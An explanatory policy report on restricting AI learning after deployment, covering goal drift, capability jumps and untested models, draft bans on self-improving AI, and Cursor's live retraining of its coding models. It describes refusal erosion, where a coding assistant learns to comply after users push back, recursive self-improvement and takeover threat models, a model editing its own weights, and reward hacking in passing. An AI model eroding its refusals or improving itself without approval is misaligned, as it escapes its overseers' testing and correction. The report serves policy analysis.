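# Which hazards justify restricting AI learning after deployment: goal drift, capability jumps or untested models

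## What it means for a model to learn after release, and three reasons to restrict it

Post-deployment learning means changing an AI model's weights after the developer has released the model to users, in response to what happens while they use it. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, and a large model has billions of them. In training, a developer runs the network on text or tasks, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After a very large number of these steps, the weights encode the model's abilities and its tendency to decline some requests.

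Some proposals to restrict AI would prohibit changes to a model's weights after release. Their supporters give three reasons: the model's goals may drift from those its developer trained into it, its capabilities may grow faster than anyone can contain, and the model in use may no longer be the one that was tested. Each reason requires different evidence, and perhaps different rules.

Almost all language models in public use are frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer may keep users' conversations and train a later model on them, but that training happens on a separate copy, and users see the result only in a new release. Testers depend on the freeze because it means users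 receive the same model that a company's own staff or a government institute tested, so the test report stays valid until the next release.

To illustrate the alternative, the Initiative imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. If CodeBot is frozen, programmers use the same weights for months, and then the developer gathers their feedback, trains a second version, tests it and releases it. If CodeBot learns after release, software uses every accepted, rejected or corrected suggestion to adjust the running service's weights, making suggestions like the accepted ones more likely and suggestions like the rejected ones less likely. The mathematics is the same as in ordinary training, but the data come from live use and the new weights go straight back to live users, so by its sixth month CodeBot runs on weights that did not exist when evaluators tested it.

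Learning after release has commercial advantages. A CodeBot trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake in a team's code no matter how often the team corrects it. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues that systems that still receive a reward signal after release should keep learning from it. Its examples are recommendation systems that observe what users engage with, ride-sharing platforms that count completed rides, and coding assistants that record which suggestions programmers accept. Most such systems now stop learning at release and are retrained only after their performance has dropped.

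One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things. This is a safety problem as well as an engineering one. A chatbot's trained refusals are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry or French, so an update that overwrites knowledge can overwrite refusals too.

### Four levels of adaptation

Weights are only one of the places where a system can keep what it has picked up. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a preprint of 2026, sort systems by where the change sits and how long it lasts:

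- A frozen system treats each query separately. The same input gives the same spread of possible answers for every user and at any date.
- An in-context system takes account of earlier turns in a conversation, which remain in its context window (the text that the model can process at one time). The effect ends with the session.
- A storage-based system writes notes or files to an external store and reads them in later sessions. Its weights stay fixed.
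- In a parameter-based system the weights themselves change in response to experience, and the change persists across sessions.

The preprint expresses the distinction as a formula. Let $z_{s,t}$ be a system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, including past inputs, stored memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input $x$ from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for all $s$ and $t$, so the distribution depends only on the input. In the other systems, some part of $z$ changes, so the distribution of answers to the same question may be different next month.

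This use of "frozen" is stricter than the term "frozen model", which in this report covers any model with fixed weights, even one inside a system with memory. Many products combine fixed weights with memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertises an "Active Memory" that carries details from one conversation to the next, which by that description is storage-based adaptation. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests how much agents with frozen weights can learn this way. During a task, the agent has only its tools and the conversation. After a failed attempt, the experimenters supply the verified sequence of actions once, much as a company might file the correct resolution of a customer's ticket, and the memory system can draw on it in later tasks.

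Memory also changes a model's behaviour, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative singles out weights because changes to them are harder to repair. An operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but no one knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a network's weights while leaving the rest alone. A developer who has kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment) can restore it, but this discards everything useful the model has learned since. Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour, though. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that long conversations already weaken the abilities and safeguards of current language models, and a rule against changing weights would not solve that problem.

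The hazards below concern learning that changes a model's weights. This belongs to the parameter-based level, where Pacchiardi and colleagues also place changes to an agent's architecture. Weight updates can run separately for each user, which creates more models to test, or centrally on a single model that serves everyone, which spreads each mistake to all users at once.

### Continuous updates, gated updates and new versions

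As the Initiative describes it, CodeBot receives continuous updates, meaning that weight changes reach its users without a separate test and release decision. In a gated update, the developer holds the new weights as a checkpoint until they pass set tests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a gate for Cursor's coding models, which the company retrains on user behaviour several times a day. An ordinary new version is a larger, less frequent change. The developer trains it away from users, tests it, decides to release it and usually gives it a new name.

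New versions and one-off fine-tuning (extra training that a user deliberately starts) fall outside what Pacchiardi and colleagues mean by continual learning, because neither adapts continuously and on its own. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since data from use can also go into a new version. The Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported in June 2026 that Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew on coding data from Cursor. But people who used earlier Grok models did not change those models' weights by using them, and a rule about learning in deployment would not obviously cover such a release.

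Gated updates have also been studied outside language models. The software that plans a self-driving car's path keeps changing after deployment as new driving logs arrive. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares each update with the planner already in service and assigns one of three release verdicts. Across 12 training runs of one planner, the updated planner's score in closed-loop simulation, where its own decisions affect what happens next, had dropped by the end of learning and stayed down. Backward transfer, a common measure of forgetting, showed no detectable change. It compares the final score with the score just after each piece of learning, so it misses any loss already present by then. A gate that relied on backward transfer, rather than a comparison with the planner in service, could have approved an update that drove worse than the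 planner it replaced.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, says that learning that changes parameters must pass a gate, with version control and regression testing (repeating old tests to see whether anything has got worse). How much each of the three hazards matters depends on the kind of update. A continuous update reaches users before anyone has examined it. A gated update is tested first, but users are still exposed to whatever the tests miss. Testing a new version leaves the same gaps, though the developer has more time to look for them.

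### What developers had deployed by the end of 2026

As of December 2025, Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, knew of no laboratory that had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) attributes the delay to the technique, which was not yet robust enough for large language models. Public accounts up to late November 2026 include no confirmed exception, and the leading developers still release separate, named models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and began offering a conversational variant of Sol in ChatGPT six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, from the same month, lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and two new models from Google, Hydrogen and Neon.

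These products mostly store what they retain from use as text. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a Pathways AI commentary from around August 2026, calls continual learning at present "entirely explicit", meaning that software assembles large collections of text files and inserts the relevant ones into the model's context. The commentary describes an assistant whose weights change every night as a hope for the future.

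Some narrower products, including Cursor's, do update a model's weights by learning from users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes another example in ChatGPT, a router that decides which of several models should answer a question. According to the card, OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. This description covers only the router, not the models that wrote the answers. The start-up Trajectory sells something closer to CodeBot. Inc. Russia reports that a customer takes an open-source model, connects Trajectory's platform to its own work applications and collects data on the model's performance. The platform then retrains the model automatically. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. The founders compare their approach to recursive self-improvement,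 in which an AI system improves its own successors, but they insist that a human stays in control of the training.

The boldest claims concern Grok. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, says that this model, in public beta from February 2026, has a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates its capabilities every week from real-world usage. Without a technical account from xAI, this is thin evidence. Frequent improvement also has other explanations. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide* reports that Musk said in July that users of Grok 4.5 should notice gains every week. He was speaking of the usefulness of the Grok Build harness, the software around the model, which engineers can improve without changing the model's weights.

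Research has moved closer to models that learn after release. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented on 27 October 2026. While taking input, the model holds new information in short-term components. It then stops taking input for a scheduled "sleep", during which the method transfers that information into previously dormant parameters and trains the model further on its own generated samples. People fix the architecture and the training rules in advance. Google has not announced a product that works this way, and the maths tests used a fairly small open model of 8 billion parameters.

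The evidence about post-deployment learning in general-purpose models is indirect. It comes from specialised products, ordinary updates that went wrong and laboratory experiments, and how well it applies to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is open to dispute.

### Three hazards and the traces they would leave

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's behaviour by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Either can change without the other, so measuring both can distinguish capability jumps from goal drift.

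Goal drift is a change in what a model tends to pursue, value or refuse, away from what its developer trained. If it occurs, tests should show that the model's dispositions have changed while its ability has stayed roughly constant. For example, it might solve about as many maths problems as before but lie more often, flatter users, or help with requests it used to decline. The change may also appear in behaviour far removed from what the training rewarded. In one case cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model more inclined to mention goblins. This was harmless and came from deliberate training by a developer, but it shows that rewarding one trait can unintentionally change another.

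Refusal erosion, the loss of trained refusals without evidence of a new goal, is a milder change that is often mistaken for goal drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative shows how it might happen to CodeBot with no attacker involved. Some users push back when CodeBot declines a request, and many of them are security professionals with a legitimate need. Because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to comply after pushback. After thousands of conversations, it does so more readily for everyone. CodeBot has become less safe, but nothing in the example suggests that it has a new goal. To support a claim of goal drift, an investigator would need to see a consistent new tendency across unrelated situations.

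A capability jump is a gain in ability so large or fast that the safeguards chosen for the model are no longer adequate. A single large step would be enough. The more alarming version is runaway improvement, in which each gain makes the next one larger or quicker, and this should be visible in a series of measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first update adds one point to a test score. If every gain is the same size, twenty updates add 20 points. If each gain is a tenth larger than the one before, twenty updates add about 57 points, and the score keeps rising faster. If each gain is a tenth smaller, they add just under 9 points, and the total never reaches 10, however many updates follow. The score rises in all three cases, so evidence of runaway improvement has to come from comparing successive gains, on a test hard enough that the model doesn't reach the maximum score.

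A single improvement is therefore little evidence of whether the next would come more easily. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to practice problems in mathematics. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. But every session started from the original weights, so no gain could build on an earlier one, and the experiment tested only whether a model can improve itself once. The newspaper found no independent replication.

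An unassessed artifact is a model in use that differs from the one whose test results people rely on. The sign of this hazard is that the test results no longer describe the model, even if it has become more cautious or more accurate since its evaluation. With continuous updates, the hazard comes from changing the weights without testing again, so identifying it requires no special theory of how learning goes wrong. Its seriousness depends on how much the model has changed. A tiny change may leave every result accurate enough to use, while a large one can also disrupt the methods developers use to make models safe, many of which assume a single static base model, as the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out.

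The hazards can occur together, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Suppose CodeBot gets better at exploiting software vulnerabilities by learning from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Its old capability test is out of date, and its ability may now exceed what its safeguards can handle. But the improvement hasn't compounded, and its goals may be unchanged.

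### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow differ in almost every respect, ranging from a product update that lasted a few days to statutes on medical devices, but four questions make it possible to compare them.

1. What changed? The answer may be the model's dispositions, its abilities, or only the match between the model and its test results. It also matters whether the change sat in the weights or in the software and stored text around them.
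2. How much did it change, and how fast? A shift that takes months leaves time for ordinary testing, and one that takes hours may not.
3. Who noticed, and did anyone undo it? Developers may catch a problem through their own monitoring, or learn of it from angry users. Restoring an earlier checkpoint is a quick remedy if the developer has kept one and still controls the copies in use.
4. Would a full ban on post-deployment learning have prevented the harm, and would a narrower rule have done the same? One narrower rule is a compulsory gate. Another is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from its tested checkpoint before someone must test it again. In some cases even a full ban would have made no difference, because the harm arrived in an ordinary new version that the developer had trained, tested and chosen to release.

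## What proposed bans on self-improving AI would prohibit, and why

Since 2024, campaigners, scientists and legislators have drafted several rules against AI that improves itself. Most target software that could take over the work of AI researchers, which is very different from a coding assistant like CodeBot that learns from programmers' corrections. Whether such a rule would also stop CodeBot from learning depends on a few words in its text, such as "itself", "approval" and "autonomy".

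### The argument from recursive improvement

The proposals aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, which ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* explains how AI might reach that level. Its premise is that AI will eventually surpass people at every cognitive task, including AI research. A company whose model outperformed its best researchers at improving AI would have a strong incentive to let the model do the research. The model could then build a successor that was even better at research, which could do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement. An "intelligence explosion" is recursive self-improvement that begins at a distinct point and leads to very fast, perhaps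 uncontrollable growth. The Institute argues that if people lost control of AI at that point, they could never regain it.

The argument doesn't require a model to learn after release, because each model in the chain could be an ordinary new version, frozen before release. A ban on post-deployment learning would not stop that loop, and a ban on automated research would not cover CodeBot unless the drafters worded it broadly. Whether user data could drive its own loop is a separate question.

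Recent evidence for the argument also comes from inside laboratories. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. That supports the premise that AI can speed up AI research, but one doubling of the pace doesn't establish that each gain makes the next one larger.

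Politicians sometimes treat self-improvement as something a finished superintelligence does, whereas the Future of Life Institute treats it as the way a company might build one. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced a ban in the British Parliament, told colleagues that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He had made the same case in PoliticsHome before tabling the bill.

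### "No AIs improving AIs"

ControlAI developed its policies in *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan sets four conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on the general intelligence of AI systems. The first condition bars AIs from playing a major role in research or development that improves AIs, but lets them write trivial functions or correct a programmer's typos. A language model that trains itself by optimising parameters would break this condition, and is the plan's closest example to post-deployment learning.

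ControlAI justifies its condition by citing the risk of an intelligence explosion. It wants the feedback loops in which AIs improve AIs to stay slow enough for people to understand and supervise. The condition should also make it harder for a determined group to use AI to get past the limits governments have set.

In October 2024 a critic who found the conditions on breakout and unbounded AIs reasonable objected that the condition on self-improving AI would be very burdensome and add little safety. Part of the burden comes from the vagueness of "major". Many programmers now let an assistant write a function and then edit it. They could have written the function themselves more slowly, and nobody can say how much time an assistant must save before its contribution becomes major. Laboratories would also fight a rule that obstructs their everyday research. The critic argued that the other conditions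 already deal with much of the danger. The remaining dangers are an accidental intelligence explosion, whose likelihood is disputed, and malicious developers who use AI to work faster, whom the critic thought governments could better stop by other means.

ControlAI replied that the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that a developer finds by mathematical optimisation rather than writes line by line. On this reading, the rule affects a very small share of AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone. The rejoinder was that optimisation also produces the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today, so the rule remains onerous. This seems right about present-day AI. The term exempts a hand-written search routine, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous neural networks from harmless ones, and the people who would have to comply mostly work with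 neural networks.

### The Beijing red line

At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Western and Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on a list of red lines for AI development. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* reproduces the one headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", under which no AI should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* justifies the list by the risks of misuse and loss of control, which the scientists expect to grow greatly as digital intelligence approaches or passes the human level. A follow-up that year, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, calls for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

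Unlike ControlAI's condition, the red line permits self-improvement that people have approved and helped with. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. For example, a manager at CodeBot's developer might approve learning from users once, at launch, and then let the software change the weights thousands of times. If that one approval is enough, the red line hardly restricts CodeBot, but if every improvement needs its own approval, continuous updates cross it.

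### ControlAI's bill in the British Parliament

ControlAI drafted its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section 2 defines an AI system as one "capable of adapting its behaviour" in response to inputs or a changing environment, in ways that its developers have not fully specified in advance. This definition only determines which systems the bill covers and does not make adaptation an offence. Even a frozen chatbot arguably meets it, since it responds to each user's messages in ways nobody wrote down beforehand.

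Section 14 of the draft would prohibit "automated AI research and development", the offence nearest to self-improvement, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. Some of the listed activities resemble a product learning from its users: acquiring data or training signals to improve an AI system, and designing or modifying feedback and reward mechanisms. But the offence requires the AI to act with "material autonomy". This means that the AI must determine or materially influence the aims or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved those aims or methods before each material stage.

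A separate set of provisions could affect CodeBot more. The draft lists four "precursor skills", each of which means being able to do something without meaningful human direction: attack computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money, or develop high-risk technology such as weapons. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in these skills, including screening training data and ensuring that "training, fine-tuning, reinforcement, or other optimisation processes" do not reward behaviour that contributes to them. Those words do not distinguish training before release from training after it. If CodeBot became able to break into networks on its own by learning from security researchers, its developer could be in breach even if no AI had done research. The draft would also presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence wherever someone's activities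 had materially improved a precursor skill. A conviction for recklessness would also require that the person had failed to consider the risk properly, or had gone ahead despite it, where a reasonable person would not have done so. Unless there was evidence to the contrary, breaching the prescribed precautions would establish recklessness if the breach was materially connected with the risk.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti presents such a ban as narrow, because other AI development for defence and competitiveness could continue. But AI developers generally would still have a duty to take precautions in proportion to the risk.

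Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026. Out-Law quotes a definition of superintelligence that matches the draft almost word for word: a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, police and other authorities. It also describes new criminal offences and restrictions on precursors. The bill has little chance of becoming law. Private members' bills rarely do, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support this one, though it was considering narrower measures against national security risks.

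### The Sanders–Casar bill and a treaty to halt development

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Published accounts of the bill define superintelligence in two ways. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of people across a broad range of tasks. A model built to learn from its users is easy to modify, so regulators could apply this wording to what such a model might become. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a Common Dreams report on the bill's introduction on 23 September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, and does not include the phrase about modification.

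According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, another part of it would prohibit six "precursor" traits, meaning anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside a company or outside it. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or greatly speed it up. The bill's sponsors claim that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models that leading laboratories have today.

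Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted a press release in which Casar spoke of halting AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". But according to Reason, the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" on the subject. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill.

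The sponsors' summaries do not mention learning from users. The proposed pause on advanced AI development is the provision most likely to interrupt it. The pause would last until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. It would cover learning from users only if "development" includes updating a product already in use.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. Their main concern is that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with human interests, could take over. They consider current deep learning methods highly prone to producing misaligned agents, though they support this view with general intuitions, not a full defense. They add that a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so people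 who doubt the danger of misalignment might support it too.

### A restriction on closed-loop AI

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a proposal on an online forum, comes much closer to a ban on post-deployment learning. It borrows a distinction from control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. An open-loop system carries out its plan without responding to the results, while a closed-loop system uses its results as input and can adjust. The post's example is a machine that makes paperclips. If output falls short, an open-loop machine carries on as before until somebody improves it, but a closed-loop machine with suitable circuits can improve itself.

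The proposed rule would restrict AI that can modify its behaviour without going through a training process with a human in the loop. The rationale is that someone has to choose to improve an open-loop system, and can consider at that moment whether the improvement is desirable. The post compares this to nuclear weapons, where an automatic retaliation system may be far more dangerous than one that needs a human order to launch. The rule is also supposed to make runaway growth less likely, but the case for keeping a person involved doesn't depend on how fast the system improves.

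The author concedes several problems. No system is truly open-loop, because its outputs always affect the world its inputs come from. Anyone can join two open-loop systems to make a closed one. A language model with fixed weights may still adapt through its memory and context, and a closed-loop system might pass for an open one until it was too late to control. Even systems that keep a person in the loop will go on improving and may become dangerous. The author would still impose the limits and guesses, without giving a calculation, that a moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer.

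Replies to the post object that a rule against closed loops in general would also cover systems already in use. Factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars and some heating systems work on similar principles. Engineers already limit how far and how fast these systems may adjust settings such as temperature. A drift bound applies the same idea to a model's weights.

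Another reply imagines a chatbot that learns after each session. Software breaks its answers into factual claims, sends agents to check them against trusted sources, and trains the model on the results. The writer worries about contamination. If a falsehood passes the check, the system may reject true statements that contradict it and so never get the chance to correct itself. This could happen even if the model's abilities did not grow.

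### Would these rules cover learning from clicks?

It is hard to say whether CodeBot is improving itself when it learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. CodeBot writes the suggestions, programmers accept or reject them, and training software written by engineers calculates the new weights. This is self-improvement if an AI only has to produce material for its own training, but it is a developer training a model if the improver is whoever designed and runs the training.

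Whether *A Narrow Path* would cover the update could depend on how the developer trains the chatbot. The training software is ordinary code, so it isn't a found system. But many developers train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and use its scores to train the chatbot. A reward model is a found system, and it arguably plays a major role in the training. If it does, the condition would cover the update, along with much of the training that developers now do before release.

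ControlAI's draft bill gives a clearer answer, because CodeBot's engineers alone chose the aim and the method before learning began. The first trait on the Sanders–Casar list concerns only ability, so a frozen model that could automate AI research would break the rule, while a less able model would be allowed to learn from clicks indefinitely.

The table applies the rules to three versions of CodeBot. In the third, the model chooses its own training data and rewrites its reward rule without anyone's approval. The entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, and no court or regulator has ruled on any of them.

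| Rule | Continuous updates from clicks | Gated updates from clicks | Model directs its own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, "No AIs improving AIs" | Disputable | Disputable | Prohibited |
| Beijing red line | Prohibited if each update needs approval | Allowed if a person approves each update | Prohibited |
| ControlAI's draft bill, automated research | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
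| Sanders–Casar bill, research trait | Depends on the model's abilities | Depends on the model's abilities | Probably prohibited |
| Closed-loop restriction | Prohibited | Allowed if a person decides | Prohibited |

### The hazards behind the wording

Capability is the main concern in these texts, and none of the stated rationales depends on goal drift. *A Narrow Path* cites runaway improvement, and both bills define what they prohibit by what a system can do. MIRI's researchers are most concerned about goals, but they fear that ordinary training will produce the wrong ones from the start. That is a reason to stop building such systems, whether or not their weights change later.

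Refusal erosion could also fall outside the British draft. Suppose CodeBot was always able to attack a network but used to refuse, and users have since taught it to comply. It may have become much more dangerous, but an expert who doesn't count willingness as part of a precursor skill would find no improvement in that skill.

The proposals address untested models only indirectly. ControlAI wants companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Its draft bill would let inspectors run and test a system, and Sanders and Casar want their new department to monitor frontier models throughout their lifecycle. Repeated monitoring could catch a model that had changed since its first test. But neither ControlAI's draft nor the American sponsors' summaries specify how much a model may change before an earlier test result is no longer valid.

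The closed-loop proposal would bring a person back into each improvement, which helps to establish who is responsible for it, but it wouldn't require that person to test anything. An engineer could approve CodeBot's new weights every morning without running any evaluations, and the model would comply with the restriction while its test report went out of date.

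## Cursor's coding models, retrained on user behaviour several times a day

Two models from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, come closest to the imaginary CodeBot. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent that takes a request in plain English, then searches the project, edits files and runs commands. Cursor has trained both models on their users' behaviour and sent the new weights back to users within hours. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's accounts of learning from live users date from before the purchase.

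### How Tab learned to make fewer suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change to the code whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The programmer can accept the suggestion with one key or ignore it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions programmers accept. Its engineers wanted to reduce bad suggestions, which distract programmers.

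Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so training for higher reward produces a model that makes a suggestion only when acceptance is at least that likely. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

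A separate filter could have done a similar job without changing Tab's weights. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, scored each possible suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and skipped it if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself because Tab already contains a detailed representation of the code.

To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model, considered as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $s$ for the state of the user's code, $a$ for an action, $R(s,a)$ for its reward and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the weights:

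$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

For each action, the training software calculates a small change to the weights that would make that action more likely. It scales the change by the reward, and reverses it if the reward is negative. Averaged over many users, these changes make the model more likely to take actions that people accept.

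The formula averages over actions drawn from the current model, $\pi_\theta$, so the data have to come from the current checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint often makes a clumsy suggestion that users reject, and an update makes this suggestion rare. A second update computed from the old logs would keep suppressing it because of the earlier rejections, and those logs contain no data on what the new checkpoint suggests instead. Engineers therefore have to release the new weights and see how users respond. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

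The Tab model that came out of this work makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same amount of coding with both models, the number of accepted suggestions stays about the same. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would accept about 32% of them, or 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to about 54. Programmers would then get about as much useful code as before, with fewer interruptions. This suggests that Tab got better at judging when a suggestion will help, but it isn't evidence that Tab can write code it couldn't write before.

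### A new Composer every five hours

Composer's work is harder to reward than Tab's, because a session can involve many steps and the user may respond in many ways. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described the cycle as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and its editor records how they respond.
2. Software collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
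3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights, and updates them.
4. The new checkpoint runs through several test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether a person or a program makes the decision in the last step, though the closed-loop restriction would allow the loop only if a person made that decision.

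The signal from live use is noisy. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer, explains that simulated training can repeat a task 16 or 128 times and compare the model's attempts, but a real user makes a request once. Cursor compensates with large batches of data. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that the method is inefficient because processors sit idle while they wait for the next batch of user data.

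He also says that live training can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. This limit bears on runaway improvement. Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulated sessions, and Dzhulgakov calls the live stage the "cherry on top". Cassano hopes that live training will one day play a much larger part.

### What the measured gains can and cannot show

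Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, and only Cursor has reported them. The post doesn't give the number of cycles that produced them. An improvement of 2.28% would be remarkable after one cycle, but after a hundred it might mean that the method could achieve little more. The post includes a chart of Composer's training score over successive checkpoints, but a training score can also rise through reward hacking. The three measures also don't cover general ability, since a model can become faster and less annoying without being able to solve harder problems.

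Even a long series of such figures would not show whether the model's ability was in runaway growth, because a rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users keep 80% of Composer's edits and each cycle raises this rate by 2.28% of its current value. The rate would reach 100% in the tenth cycle, after about two days, and then stop rising even if the model's ability were growing faster and faster. The rate might also fall while ability grew, if programmers began to trust the model with harder work.

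A test of ability would be better evidence, but Cursor changes its main test, CursorBench, as its users' work changes. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says that the company updates it every few months and that scores can be compared only within a version. The clearest series of scores comes from the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which tests three releases on the same tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench are public benchmarks.

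| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

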